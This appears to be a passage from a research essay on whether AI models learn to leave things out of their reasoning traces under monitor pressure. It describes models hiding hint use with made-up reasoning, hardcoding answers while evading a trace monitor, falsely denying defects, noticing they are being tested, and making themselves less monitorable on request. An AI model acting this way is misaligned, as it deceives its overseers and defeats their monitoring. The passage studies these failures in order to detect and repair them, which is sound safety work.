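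The change in the first test is evidence that Astra responds to information about monitoring in some situations. Training that penalised admissions could cause this, and so could documents that taught the model what monitors look for. But the message also specified what the monitor couldn't see, in a task where the model had been told to carry out an attack. A model that is good at guessing what a prompt's author wants might take this as a hint to stay quiet, even if its training had never favoured doing so. OpenAI didn't test an unrelated message of similar length, which would have shown whether an extra instruction alone shortened the traces.

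The result also explains little about what Astra omits in ordinary use. When OpenAI didn't mention a monitor, every successful attack in this test was evident from the traces. An investigator of a released model usually wants to explain the omissions that occur without a message about monitoring, and the message's effect is additional to any of those.

If the message makes no difference, both causes remain possible. A model whose omissions have nothing to do with monitoring would behave the same with or without the message. But a model that lost reward for every admission during training might also omit admissions all the time, if its training prompts never mentioned a monitor. In the prime-number example, a model that learned never to write "I'll just return 29" would leave it out with or without the message.

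A model may also suspect it is being watched without being told, which would make the two conditions more alike. In simulations of coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. This makes "not told" a less reliable control condition, although suspecting a test is different from suspecting a trace monitor.

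Astra could influence measurements of its monitorability. On the coding tasks with impossible constraints, it became harder to monitor when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but it didn't become easier to monitor when asked to be more monitorable. Sol's detection rate stayed about the same under both instructions. An investigator therefore can't assume that a capable model will behave the same way in a monitorability test as it does in normal use.

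### Evidence from inside the model

In *Believe it or Not*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Singhal and Kumar looked for signs of learned silence in a model's activations. They used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without. Its traces never mentioned the hints and gave made-up reasoning instead.

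Singhal and Kumar then used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a model's internal computations from simpler features. The transcoders had been trained on the original Gemma model, so where they failed to reproduce the retrained model's activations, Singhal and Kumar inferred that the retraining had added something new. The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active in the retrained model on every prompt tested, but never in the original.

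Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of failures was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof of a mechanism that conceals hints regardless of their content. But the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in how the model formatted its responses, and the part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change.

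If the measured pattern includes those formatting changes, they could produce the high correlation by themselves. Suppose each measurement is the sum of a shared formatting change with a standard deviation of 10 and a part specific to the hint with a standard deviation of 1. Even if the hint parts of the two conditions were completely unrelated, the correlation would be:

10² ÷ (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

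The two new features could likewise be involved in formatting, since they were active on every prompt. The study provides stronger evidence that such tools can find where a model has changed than that they can identify a mechanism for hiding.

Singhal and Kumar's abstract doesn't specify whether training penalised mentioning a hint, so we can't tell from it why the model learned not to mention them. If only correct answers earned reward, the omission is ordinary training drift, much as in the arithmetic experiment by Jia and colleagues, where models learned to copy a professor's guess. If mentioning a hint reduced the reward, the training included monitor pressure. The transcoders could find new computation in either case, because they compare the model with its earlier version, not with a copy trained under a different reward. They also require access to the activations, which outsiders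 don't have for most commercial models.

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that the middle and later layers of reasoning models partly encode faithfulness as directions, which are weighted combinations of activations. A probe can read such a direction, and researchers can strengthen or weaken it to steer the model. A probe might therefore reveal that a trace is unfaithful without a hint test. But a model could have the same direction whether it learned to omit things under pressure or from ordinary training.

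Other tests have the same limit, because they show how the model works now, and different training histories can lead to the same mechanism. Mediation tests, such as those by Zaman and Srivastava, can show that an unmentioned hint acted through the trace, and resampling can show how often the model would have mentioned it. Haskins and colleagues asked whether a trace could have come from an innocent scenario, which helps determine whether the evidence is missing from the trace or the monitor overlooked it.

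Intervening on the model's activations could be more informative. Suppose researchers suppressed activations that represent being monitored and the model began making the admissions it had left out, while suppressing unrelated activations had no such effect. That would be good evidence that the omissions depended on what the model had learned about monitoring, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned this from a reward or from documents. If suppressing the monitoring activations had no effect, the omissions could still be a fixed habit learned under a penalty.

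### Training the admissions back

The investigator could also retrain the model and see whether the missing information comes back. If pressure had only suppressed a tendency to disclose that information, one might expect retraining to restore it easily. Anwar and colleagues' repair method, described earlier, would suit this test because it uses neither a monitor nor labels for misbehaviour.

The method tries to increase the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt:

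I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. H is again entropy, so the right-hand side is how much the trace reduces the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading the prompt. If a model is equally likely to hardcode an answer or write a genuine solution, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which it will do. A trace that reveals which it will do provides 1 bit, and a trace that is equally likely in both cases provides none.

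The reward formula given earlier estimates this from sampled traces. Suppose there are two traces, and the output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by output length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If the probability is 0.5 after both traces, the reward is zero. Anwar and colleagues cap the reward so that differences among the top quarter have no effect, in order to concentrate on the less informative traces.

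If the model always hardcodes a problem in exactly the same way, the trace has no uncertainty to reduce, so admitting the hack brings no reward. The method therefore gives the model little direct incentive to reveal the most consistent silent hacks.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on the Qwen model that they had trained to evade a trace monitor on programming problems. They ran the recovery training with and without the constraint on changing which outputs follow a given trace:

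| | Before recovery | Recovery without constraint | Recovery with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Other failures | 2.5% | 68.6% | 24.8% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The undetected misbehaviour rate fell from about 85% of attempts to 17% with the constraint and 5% without it. Without the constraint, the monitor caught more of the remaining hacks, but one in five other programs set off a false alarm and most attempts failed. With the constraint, false alarms stayed rare and nearly half of the programs were correct.

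These improvements can happen in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model still hacks, but its trace now describes the hack. In replacement, the model writes a different trace that leads to different behaviour, such as an honest attempt at the task. An investigator can learn what the earlier traces left out only from revelation.

To find out which had happened, the experimenters had one version of the model write code from the other version's traces. The model before recovery solved 12.0% of the problems when it continued from its own traces. It solved 47.6% when it continued from traces written by the version trained with the constraint, almost as many as the 48.2% that version solved from its own traces. This is strong evidence of replacement, because the model before recovery could already write correct programs if it started from the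 right reasoning, and the recovery training mainly taught it to produce that reasoning.

There was probably some revelation as well, since the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining hacks. That share could have risen partly because hacks on harder-to-monitor problems disappeared. In the customer-support experiment, Anwar and colleagues checked this by looking only at scenarios in which the model falsely denied a defect both before and after recovery. The share caught still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so a change in scenarios doesn't explain most of the improvement.

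Successful recovery would be evidence of earlier pressure only if the method worked less well on models that hadn't been under that pressure, and it does work on some of them. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost monitorability during 200 steps of training with a brevity reward and no monitor. The method restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability score on graduate-level science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length.

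The gains on harmful requests described earlier came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Anwar and colleagues hadn't deliberately degraded. A probe of its activations also improved, with balanced accuracy on one set of requests rising from 71.4% to 80.2%. The model isn't quite free from pressure, because it was trained on text generated during the development of DeepSeek-R1 and may have picked up patterns from it. Still, these gains occurred without a known loss to reverse.

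The scores for the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. In one of Anwar and colleagues' tables, its average on the science questions is 3.66 after training, below the 3.79 they report for the original model. In the same table, the compressed model scores 3.47 after recovery, slightly below the 3.48 reported before it, which doesn't fit the 56.3% recovery. The judge may have scored the two sets of traces under different conditions. The improvements on harmful requests don't depend on these scores.

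Recovery training might restore suppressed admissions faster than it teaches a model to make admissions it never made before. Testing this would require applying the same training to models with different known histories but similar miss rates on the same task. Anwar and colleagues' models differ in size, task and type of damage, so researchers can't infer another model's history from their recovery rates.
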